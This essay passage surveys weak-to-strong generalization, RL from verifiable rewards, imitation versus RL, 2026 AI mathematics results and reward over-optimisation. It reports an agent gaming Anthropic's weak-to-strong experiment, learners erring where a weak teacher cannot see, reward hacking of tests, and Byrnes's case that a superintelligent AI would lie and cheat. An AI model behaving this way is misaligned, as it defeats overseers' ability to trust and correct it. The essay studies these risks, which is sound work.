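A learner that agreed with its teacher about everything would have the same accuracy, so any gain has to come from disagreement. Theorists have worked out when disagreement helps. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat training on a weak teacher's labels as finding the function closest to the teacher's among all those the learner can represent.

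Suppose a teacher scores two essays that are equally good and both deserve a 5. It gives one a 4 and the other an 8. The learner has a better grasp of essays and can only give these two the same score, so the closest it can get to the labels is 6 for both. Adding up the squared errors:

- The teacher's error is 1² + 3² = 10.
- The learner's error is 1² + 1² = 2.
- Their disagreement is 2² + 2² = 8.

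The learner's improvement, 10 − 2 = 8, equals its disagreement with the teacher. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the truth, the learner and the teacher form a right-angled triangle. In more general cases, the improvement is at least as large as the disagreement.

The result depends on the learner being able to represent the truth. If the essays deserved a 4 and an 8, the teacher would be perfect and the learner's disagreement would be entirely error. If the teacher scored both essays 7, the learner would copy the mistake and gain nothing. Without an assumption about the truth, a learner that disagrees with the teacher could therefore be either more or less accurate than the teacher. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) prove only that the learner's error is at most (√(teacher's error) + √disagreement)².

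The first proofs also assumed that the learner's set of functions is convex, meaning that it can represent any average of two functions it can represent. Neural networks generally don't satisfy this. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to other measures of error, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for convexity. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, a gain is more likely when the learner comes close to an averaged version of the teacher's predictions, which again suggests that the learner improves by averaging out the teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the main limits on the learner are the quality of the weak teacher and overfitting to its labels.

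### Why pre-training matters

In the essay example, the learner improves on the labels because it already treats the two essays alike. A language model gets that kind of knowledge from pre-training, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. Yao, Wang and colleagues tested how much of it a learner needs in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). They took 154 snapshots of the language model Pythia-6.9B from different points in its pre-training, and 317 of a similar model, OLMo-7B. They then trained each snapshot to judge which of two replies is more helpful or less harmful, using labels from a much smaller model.

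The earliest snapshots, including about the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat the teacher. Later ones beat it by a margin that grew and then levelled off. Yao and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which a learner that starts from random settings makes no progress on a hard enough concept, even with correct labels. A pre-trained learner starts close enough to the truth for training to improve it, until the teacher's systematic errors stop the improvement.

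Yao and colleagues conclude that a learner needs pre-training to beat its teacher. That seems right for language models in practice, but their experiment made the conclusion almost inevitable. They kept each snapshot's internal settings fixed and trained only a simple final layer, so a snapshot that had learned nothing about helpfulness had little chance of learning it from the labels. They also acknowledge that a learner can beat its teacher without pre-training under specific assumptions. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for a simple form of regression, where a teacher that has fitted too much noise can train a learner that smooths some of it away.

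### Copying the teacher's errors

Weak-to-strong training trains the learner to predict the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data and plain training, the learner would imitate the teacher perfectly and be no more accurate. Their experiments showed early signs of this when the learner was much stronger than the teacher. The learner's accuracy against the correct answers often rose and then fell before it had seen all the labels once.

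More encouragingly, larger learners copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for superhuman models. Their large models had never trained on text by small models, so the small models' mistakes were hard to predict. A superhuman model will have trained on a great deal of human writing and may easily predict human mistakes. It could then learn to report what its human teacher would believe instead of what it has worked out. They also note that their models had probably seen many of the test tasks in human text. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in human text, so it may be harder to elicit.

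Imitation harms a learner that is already better than its teacher. In Feng, Gao and colleagues' *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the learner initially scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Its teacher, a model about a fifth of its size, scored 51.3%. Training the learner to match the teacher lowered its score to about 50%.

Feng and colleagues got a better result from the same teacher by comparing it with an earlier version of itself. Reinforcement learning had raised the teacher's score from 28.5% to 51.3%. For each token, they rewarded the learner with the log of the probability the teacher gave that token after this training minus the log of the probability it gave before. A token whose probability had doubled received a reward of ln 2, about 0.69. The learner's score rose to 63.1%. As in D-REX, the difference between a worse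 and a better version of one policy indicates a direction of improvement, and the learner can follow it from a higher starting point. But the teacher had improved by training on problems with checkable answers, so the useful information originally came from an answer checker.

The largest recent gains also relied on correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better weak-to-strong methods. Two human researchers had spent seven days refining earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small open models. After five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, the AI agents recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, but it brought no statistically significant improvement on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic notes that it tested only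 one idea there and used a simple scoring method.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical. Their conclusion is convincing for problems with a score to maximise. The agents could send every idea to a server that returned how much of the gap it recovered, which requires knowing the right answers. People supervising a superhuman system would have no such server and would have to choose a method before finding out whether it worked. One agent noticed that the strong model's most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and used that answer every time. Anthropic disqualified the entry for gaming the experiment.

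### Errors where the teacher cannot see

Average accuracy doesn't show which cases a learner gets wrong. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a strong model's mistakes are concentrated in cases that its weak teacher doesn't understand. They trained strong models on a weak model's judgements about which of two replies is less harmful, and added a second objective that conflicted with the first. In one version, this second objective directly rewarded harmful choices, and in a more realistic version it came from a set of examples that favoured helpful replies.

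The second objective made the learner get some cases wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues measured the share of these errors that fell on cases a strong model trained on correct labels knew well and the weak teacher did not. In the first set of experiments, the share was generally about 20% or more, and sometimes over half. As the gap in ability between learner and teacher widened, the share grew faster than the number of cases that only the strong model knew well. Training through a model of intermediate ability reduced the share somewhat, but using only labels that were correct and that the teacher was sure of did not.

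Yang and colleagues call this deception, but it doesn't require intent to deceive. Where the teacher is unsure, its labels are close to 50–50 or often wrong, so a competing objective can easily override them. That would also explain why keeping only the confident labels did not help, since doing so removes whatever guidance there was in the uncertain cases. When Yang and colleagues left out the competing objective, they found a similar pattern but could not tell whether it came from the learner or from the teacher's wrong labels. Either way, the practical danger is that the learner's mistakes are concentrated where the teacher is least likely to notice them.

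Osooli and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't depend on catching each mistake. Across four ways of training the weak and strong models, they counted cases in which the strong model was confidently wrong while the weak one was close to undecided. Of the quantities they compared, the variance of the strong model's scores correlated most strongly with these cases. Developers could use this variance to judge which models to distrust, but not to identify which individual answers to distrust.

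The email teacher can have both kinds of fault. She forgets attachments at random, but most of her emails show that she means to include them, and each of the methods above can use that evidence. If she also flatters every client, the methods are less likely to help. Sampling at a low temperature would make the flattery constant. D-REX would learn to reward it, because adding noise would disrupt it. A strong model trained on her labels would drop it only if something from pre-training outweighed her consistent approval. In alignment, these methods can therefore be trusted to improve on a teacher only where her data already contain evidence of the right behavior. Correcting a consistent fault requires information from elsewhere, such as verifiable rewards or the results of self-play games.

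## Training on results, and how far imitation alone can go

Outcome-based reinforcement learning gets that outside information from the results of the learner's own attempts. A common version works like this:

1. Give the learner a task x and sample several complete attempts y from its current policy.
2. Give each attempt a reward R that depends only on the result.
3. Work out the average reward b for the batch.
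4. Shift the policy's parameters in the direction that increases the sum of (R − b)·ln π(y|x) over the attempts.
5. Repeat with new attempts from the changed policy.

Suppose the email assistant answers eight similar messages, and two of its replies get a response within a day. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the two successful replies more likely and the other six less likely.

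Behavioural cloning uses almost the same formula, except that the attempts are the teacher's and each one has a weight of 1. Because reinforcement learning uses the learner's own attempts, it can strengthen behaviour that no teacher has ever shown. But the learner first has to produce that behaviour by chance. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight attempts has only a 0.8% chance of containing a success. If all eight fail, R − b is zero for each of them and the learner learns nothing from the batch.

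### AlphaGo with and without human games

DeepMind built Go programs both with and without human data, so the two approaches can be compared. The 2016 AlphaGo, which played move 37, learned first by imitating people. David Silver and colleagues trained a network on about 30 million positions from human games, until it could predict a human player's next move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of this network by having it play earlier versions of itself, and the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

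AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations before each move, and this search worked better with candidate moves from the imitator than with those from the improved copy. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and random play (Silver et al., *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, 2017). Before each move it ran 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by a network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. Training adjusted the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves that the search favoured. A better network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

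For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted about 54% of the moves in a collection of professional games, while the self-taught network predicted about 49%. Although the self-taught network was worse at predicting experts' moves, it was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

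Go suits this kind of training because its goal is perfectly specified and a computer can simulate it exactly. A commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's website points out another advantage. The network learned to imitate a stronger version of itself, itself plus search, which gave it hundreds of bits of information per game. (A bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.) A system that learned only whether it had won would get at most one bit per game.

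### Verifiable rewards

Language models aren't playing a game with a winner, so developers score their answers with an automatic check. The reward is 1 if the final number matches the answer key, the program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts the proof, and 0 otherwise. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains, this check replaces the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the rest of the training loop stays the same.

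The model usually writes a chain of thought, a long stretch of working, before it answers. The check covers only the answer, so the model can find a way of working that suits it better than any human's. It can also get full marks for a wrong argument that happens to end in the right number, or for reward hacking, such as writing a program that exploits a gap in its tests.

Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made the general case for such training in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that human data that could still improve a strong system is running out in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that human data can't contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered yet. Human data also passes on human errors. A system that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits,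 and one that learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To get further, either system would have had to make predictions, test them and learn from the results. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards to be based on an action's measured consequences, not on a person's opinion of it beforehand.

One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal proofs. It started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This is good evidence that a system can keep learning from experience after human data runs out, but weaker evidence that it could do without human data, since AlphaProof needed some to get started.

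### How much ability comes from imitation

In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake, with prediction as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* applies this comparison to modern language models, but adds that reinforcement learning may now take up a larger share of the computation than the cherry suggests.

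The philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information models get from imitation and from training on results in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). When a model learns to predict text, each token gives it at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 once it has become good at predicting. A pass-or-fail reward gives it at most 1 bit, and the model may have to write 10,000 tokens before receiving it, or a million on the longest tasks. The reward averages a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time, and at a success rate of 1% it averages 0.08 bits. Ord concludes that switching from predicting text to training on results cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million.

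Steven Byrnes used this estimate in mid-2026 to argue that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation. Even if reinforcement learning took up half the computation, he reckoned, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He illustrated the point with invented numbers. Suppose a random policy would complete some task with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance of picking 20 particular tokens in order from a vocabulary of 100,000. Imitation raises the probability to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it from there to 90%. If each doubling counts as one "bit of selection", the contributions are

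imitation: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

reinforcement learning: log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits.

Byrnes also pointed to models' chains of thought. Checking only the final answer does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, so a model shaped mainly by reinforcement learning should drift towards strings of tokens that look random to people. Current models' reasoning can be odd, but it is still recognisably human text. A commenter replied that readable reasoning shows little about the computation behind it, just as a mathematician may have a wordless insight and still write it up in ordinary terms. Byrnes answered that he was ruling out only a complete transformation of the model, which seems a fair reading of this evidence.

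The 322 bits are less informative than they look, because most of them measure the distance between random tokens and sensible text. By the same count, a mathematician owes most of her ability to having learned to read, which is true in a way but doesn't tell us what her doctorate added. The practical value of a bit also varies. Raising a model's chance of success at a task from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1% may still leave it useless for that task, whereas at 90% it can do the task reliably. Byrnes accepts this and calls the contribution of reinforcement learning huge. When a commenter asked why companies would use perhaps a fifth of their computation on something so inefficient, he answered that the only more efficient way they know to get the same improvement is to copy a model that already has it. Companies do that whenever they can, but copying can't take them past the best existing model.

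Millidge (2026) argues in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* that reinforcement learning can achieve so much with so little information because all the information in the reward is about completing the task. Predicting text, by comparison, teaches a model a great deal that has no bearing on whether it will complete a particular task, such as the exact wording of the next sentence. Strong gains from reinforcement learning can therefore appear after as few as ten updates. But because it can supply only a few bits, it works when the model already almost has the ability. If the model never succeeds, developers first give it "mid-training", which is more imitation, on data that resembles the task. Older systems that learned Atari games from scratch had to get everything from the reward, so they needed enormous amounts of play.

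Ord expects reinforcement learning to produce abilities that are deep but narrow. One DeepMind program was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child. Language models get their breadth from human text, and Ord expected their progress to slow near the top of the human range because they would run out of better techniques to copy.

The amount of information is an even worse guide to what matters for alignment. One commenter on Byrnes's argument noted that a model stores facts with no bearing on safety, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, while a complete reinforcement learning program fits into about 500 lines of code. A model's goals and reasoning habits might be just as compact, so a few bits from reinforcement learning could be enough to set them. Byrnes, who expects reinforcement learning to make systems ruthless, largely agreed, but added that imitation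 also supplies goals. A base model given "I'm cold" may well continue with a plan to put on a coat, and once the model can use tools, such a continuation becomes an action.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They took base models and versions of the same models trained with verifiable rewards, and gave both many attempts at each problem. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

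1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 0.1% chance of solving it in one attempt and a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000. The trained models did better than the base models when each had a single attempt. With enough attempts, up to about 1,000, the base models caught up and often solved more problems than the trained ones. Training had made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve, but less likely to solve some that they could have solved occasionally.

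Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found the opposite in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer, over 2,000 steps, on a mix of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The starting model had already learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, so it was not a pure base model.

Byrnes was not convinced that these abilities were new, partly because Liu and colleagues' graphs stop at 256 attempts. Suppose a solution takes 20 correct steps in a row and the starting model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so nobody will see it succeed. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will complete the solution 36% of the time, even though it could already take each step before training. Byrnes also cites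 research on the inner workings of such models, which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly teaches them when to use strategies they already have, such as backtracking or re-examining an assumption.

This would reconcile the two results, but whether an ability is new then depends on how "new" is defined. A base model gives some probability, however tiny, to almost any text, including proofs that nobody has found. If an ability counts as old whenever the base model could have shown it once in 10²⁰ attempts, hardly anything will count as new. A more useful test of whether a learner can surpass its teachers is what it can do in a practical number of attempts. By that standard, Liu and colleagues' result does show a new ability. Both experiments used small, open models from 2025, so neither is strong evidence about today's largest models.

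### The mathematics results of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Byrnes wrote that he could not recall any demonstration of a language model mastering a field far from anything people had thought about. He contrasted language models with DeepMind's programs, which used self-play to surpass centuries of human ideas about Go and chess in days.

He was thinking mainly of a result from May, when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks. An imitator that had read very widely could plausibly do what the model did.

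The autumn's results are harder to explain this way. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. The proof comes with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had been working towards a proof for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), by her husband, quotes her first reactions, including that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a redundant way of writing information so that a few spot checks can show whether it was written correctly. She noted that the new code was neither of the two familiar candidates, the long code and the short code.

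Byrnes had also expected mathematicians to absorb AI results quickly, because the results would fit into frameworks they already had. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Some of the difficulty came from bad writing. Moshkovitz complained of irrelevant citations and had to ask another AI model to assemble the main claims, which were scattered through the paper. She also thought a proof with a more natural code might exist. Her reaction is good evidence that the construction was unfamiliar to an expert, but mathematicians will need longer to find out whether it contains an idea they can use elsewhere.

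More followed in November:

- The mathematician Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean, as reported by Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.
- Anthropic and OpenAI each proved, on the same day, that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP conjecture that had been open since the 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two proofs, which give slightly different bounds.
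- OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4. The surprise for Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was the proof that no method can do better, which he had never expected to be much easier than P ≠ NP.

Nobody had a proof of any of these for a model to copy, so on these problems the models have surpassed all their human teachers. This conclusion no longer depends on how anyone counts bits. Little is public about which part of the training is responsible.

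OpenAI calls the system behind its October results an internal frontier model. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model began training on August 28 and had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by September 21. Twenty-four days is short for training a large model from scratch, so it probably started from an existing one, though that is a guess. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but its announcement does not describe the training data, the rewards or the amount of reinforcement learning.

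Some clues about the 2026 model's training come from an earlier OpenAI model that attempted the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its developers told Scientific American that they used reinforcement learning and let the model think for hours, where they had previously allowed minutes. According to a statement reproduced by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, they also used new general-purpose techniques for tasks that are hard to verify, such as olympiad proofs, which can take experts hours to grade. If the 2026 model was trained with those techniques, its training may have used more than automatic checks.

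So the autumn's results count against the idea that learning from human text confines a model to human ideas. But they don't refute Byrnes's claim about shares, because imitation may have supplied nearly all the concepts and single steps, while reinforcement learning may have made the model reliable enough to string thousands of those steps together, as in the 20-step example. OpenAI could test this by giving the base model the same problems and a very large number of attempts. One commenter asked Byrnes whether anyone had tried something similar on a 2026 frontier model, using programming tasks or competition problems.

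### Whether an imitator could learn as people do

This leaves open whether imitation alone could reach superhuman ability. One way would be to copy how people learn as well as what they know. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines *continual learning* as a system's ability to keep improving for as long as it exists. A 15-year-old can become a world expert by 35. An imitator that could reproduce that process and then keep it going might discover things that no record contains.

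In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues that a model can't learn how to keep learning by imitating a learner. He imagines an imitator that watches another program learn the Atari game Breakout from scratch. Over a million rounds, the program improves by changing its own parameters, while the imitator learns to predict its moves. Developers then freeze the imitator's parameters, as they usually do with language models, and let it play. To keep improving as the program did, the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of millions of parameter changes without changing its own parameters. An ideal predictor with unlimited computation could do this, because it would consider every possible program, including the right learning algorithm. A real network can learn only what its design allows it to compute. Similarly, Byrnes thinks, a language model can imitate a man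 called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, but it can't imitate the month of learning, at least not well enough to continue into a field missing from its data.

Byrnes argues that a language model can't make up for having fixed parameters by writing notes to itself and reading them later. He imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A network processes each token in a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To understand eigenvectors, the model first has to understand matrix multiplication, and before that it has to understand matrices. A long enough chain of such concepts will exceed the number of layers. According to Byrnes, notes don't help because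 a model with unchanged parameters can't follow them any better than it can follow the textbooks.

His critic in the comments thought they might help. The end of one pass through the network can produce a sentence such as "you can think of a matrix as a linear transformation", and the first layers of the next pass can start from there. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers. The critic agreed that current models would fail Byrnes's test but thought larger ones might pass. According to Byrnes, nobody has run the experiment.

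The central object in the Unique Games proof was new, so the model presumably had to define it and then reason with it at length without having seen it in training. That is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Byrnes's view, that models cannot work with concepts that exist only in their notes. But adding one new construction to a well-developed field in a few hours of thinking is much less than developing a whole missing subject over 20 years.

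Another researcher, in a separate exchange with Byrnes, attributes the problem to current imitators rather than to imitation itself. Developers could build a system that keeps changing its parameters while it works, and train it to match a person's behaviour over a long period, including how the person improves. To match the person, the system would have to learn as the person does. Byrnes accepts that this could work in principle if developers had already written down a family of learning algorithms that included the human one, because imitation would then only have to pick out the right member. Most of the difficulty would lie in writing down the family, which nobody knows how to do.

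The two also disagreed about whether an imitator that had watched a chess program rise from a rating of 0 to 2500 by playing itself could continue the rise to 3500. Byrnes doubts it. The other researcher thinks a future imitator could, if it had a simulator and played about as many games as the program would need. That is a large concession, because a system that improves by playing millions of games is learning from their results, even if it learned to do so by imitation.

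The same researcher acknowledges a further difficulty with imitating human teachers. Someone might want an imitation of a scientist who works on a problem for 1,000 years. No human has lived that long, so nobody knows what a faithful imitation would do in the later centuries, and developers would have no record to check it against.

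## What goes wrong when a flawed reward is pursued past human level

Few rewards capture the goal as exactly as a win at Go or a verified proof. Most are proxies, measurements that usually correlate with what the designers want. A proxy can work well while a system behaves roughly as people do, then fail once the system gets much better at scoring on it.

### Why a harmless error becomes harmful

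Suppose the email assistant's developers fit a reward model to its teacher's ratings. The reward model gives its highest scores to replies that invent a deadline, because every deadline in the replies she rated was real. The cloned assistant invents a deadline in only one draft in 10,000, so this flaw hardly matters.

Now the developers have the assistant write n drafts of each reply and send the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. The chance that at least one draft invents a deadline, and therefore gets the highest score, is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 0.1% for 10 drafts, 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. The reward model is still as accurate on typical drafts, but with more drafts to choose from, the assistant is more likely to send one of the rare drafts that the model scores wrongly.

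Some disappointment is inevitable even without such a flaw. If each score is the reply's true quality plus a random error, the highest-scoring reply probably has both high quality and an error in its favor. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a formula which implies that only half of the apparent improvement is real when quality and error follow independent bell curves with equal variance. True quality still rises with the score, so errors of this kind make a search less useful but not harmful.

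True quality can fall when the search reaches replies unlike any that people have rated. If longer answers were always better among the rated replies, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. A policy trained on it will write longer and longer answers, even after the extra length stops helping. Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

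### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, wanted to know how far optimisation against a flawed reward can go before it does harm. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labelled pairs of replies, and the researchers used the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

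They measured the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the learner-first KL divergence. With the gold score set to zero at the start, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The number α reflects how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. Both depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of drafts. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve R = d(1 − 0.2d) gives:

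| Distance d | KL divergence | Drafts per reply | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.8 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 2.5 and falls back to its starting value of zero at d = 5. Reaching d = 5 with best-of-n would take 200 billion drafts, so the method is fairly safe in practice. Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to data with up to 1,000 drafts and found that it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is a distance of only about 3.2. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further, because each update starts from the previous update's policy. On its fitted curve, the true reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, compared with twice for best-of-n.

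Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their errors did less damage. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

These were models of the GPT-3 generation, and Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating from them. The policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the researchers expected the curves might break down for policies that could. The design also leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what they want, because the gold score is correct by definition.

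### How much a reward can bear

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The improvement that M comparisons can support, within a KL divergence of K from the starting policy, grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

The theory treats the quality of each possible reply as an independent draw from a bell curve. A learner given M comparisons sees at most 2M replies and knows nothing about the rest, so on average it can't beat the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of many such draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The KL divergence K from the starting policy sets a separate limit, and the smaller of the two applies. Once K exceeds ln M, moving further from the starting policy doesn't improve true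 quality any further and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Real reward models do generalise to replies that nobody compared, so the theory is unrealistic, but its formula fits well. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation. If the formula holds more widely, making strong optimisation safe through human feedback would take a very large number of comparisons, since going from a thousand to a million would raise the achievable improvement by only about 41%.

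In the worked curve, too much optimisation eventually makes the policy no better than it was at the start, and then worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when such over-optimisation would be catastrophic. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and compare an untrained humanoid robot with a superintelligent one. The untrained robot moves its joints at random, so it falls over and does little damage. The superintelligent robot maximises a randomly chosen reward, so it would rearrange the world to suit that reward, and the result would probably be worthless to people.

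A reward that designers write down or learn from data lies somewhere between a random reward and the true one. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, an agent whose ability is limited to the right degree produces valuable outcomes, much as the true reward peaks in Gao and colleagues' experiments. These results depend mainly on the condition that nearly all the outcomes extreme optimisation could bring about are far worse than the present. This condition is plausible for an agent that can remake the world, but much less so for one that can only edit a spreadsheet.

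### Byrnes's argument that superintelligence will be ruthless

These results assume a system that really does pursue its reward. Steven Byrnes expects this of any superintelligent AI, and he argues for it in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI that could run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences would not be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.
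2. Only two explanations work in practice. The AI imitates people who can do such things, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Byrnes calls this search consequentialism.
3. Imitation can't get far beyond the human record, so superintelligence requires consequentialism.
4. Consequentialism is ruthless by default. The AI will lie, cheat and disregard people's lives whenever that serves its objective.

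Byrnes gives the example of an AI with the objective that a person should be happy. A powerful search maximises the probability that the person is happy, and forcibly drugging the person scores well. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He says that people who built reinforcement learning agents before language models became dominant saw such behaviour all the time. He expects this ruthlessness "by default", meaning without techniques that nobody has invented yet, and he does not object to ruthless programs that play chess or design chips.

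The first step is hard to dispute. The second divides the possibilities too sharply, because a system can both imitate and pursue a goal. The 2016 AlphaGo did this when it searched among moves suggested by a network trained to imitate human players. A language model trained on results also starts with human ways of doing things, which influence the methods it considers. One reader suggested that people also learn by noticing surprises, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. Byrnes replied that surprises change what people believe, while his question is how they choose what to do. His answer is fair, but it doesn't address systems that combine imitation with pursuing a goal.

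For the third step, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity invented writing, science and industry with no outside help, but he thinks today's language models could not do the same. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and unless they judged ideas by their results, their errors would accumulate. A commenter objected that a perfect imitation of people would invent things as people do, so the failure would only show that current models imitate badly. This is true by definition, but nobody knows how to build the better imitator. The mathematics results of 2026 show that language models can already go beyond their teachers, though not that they could do so for centuries unaided. If this ability came from training on results, as seems likely, it supports Byrnes's view that imitation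 alone is not enough.

The fourth step is the most important for alignment and the most disputed. People also pursue goals, but most aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, which evolution gave us and nobody knows how to build into an AI. The same commenter thought that a model trained first on human text might already have something similar and keep it, becoming a consequentialist with human-like goals. Byrnes answered that as the sealed models learned more, the human text would shape them less and less, until they were shaped entirely by the results they were selecting for. The commenter was arguing the optimists' side, but personally expected developers to make such a system ruthless by accident unless they were very skilled or very lucky.

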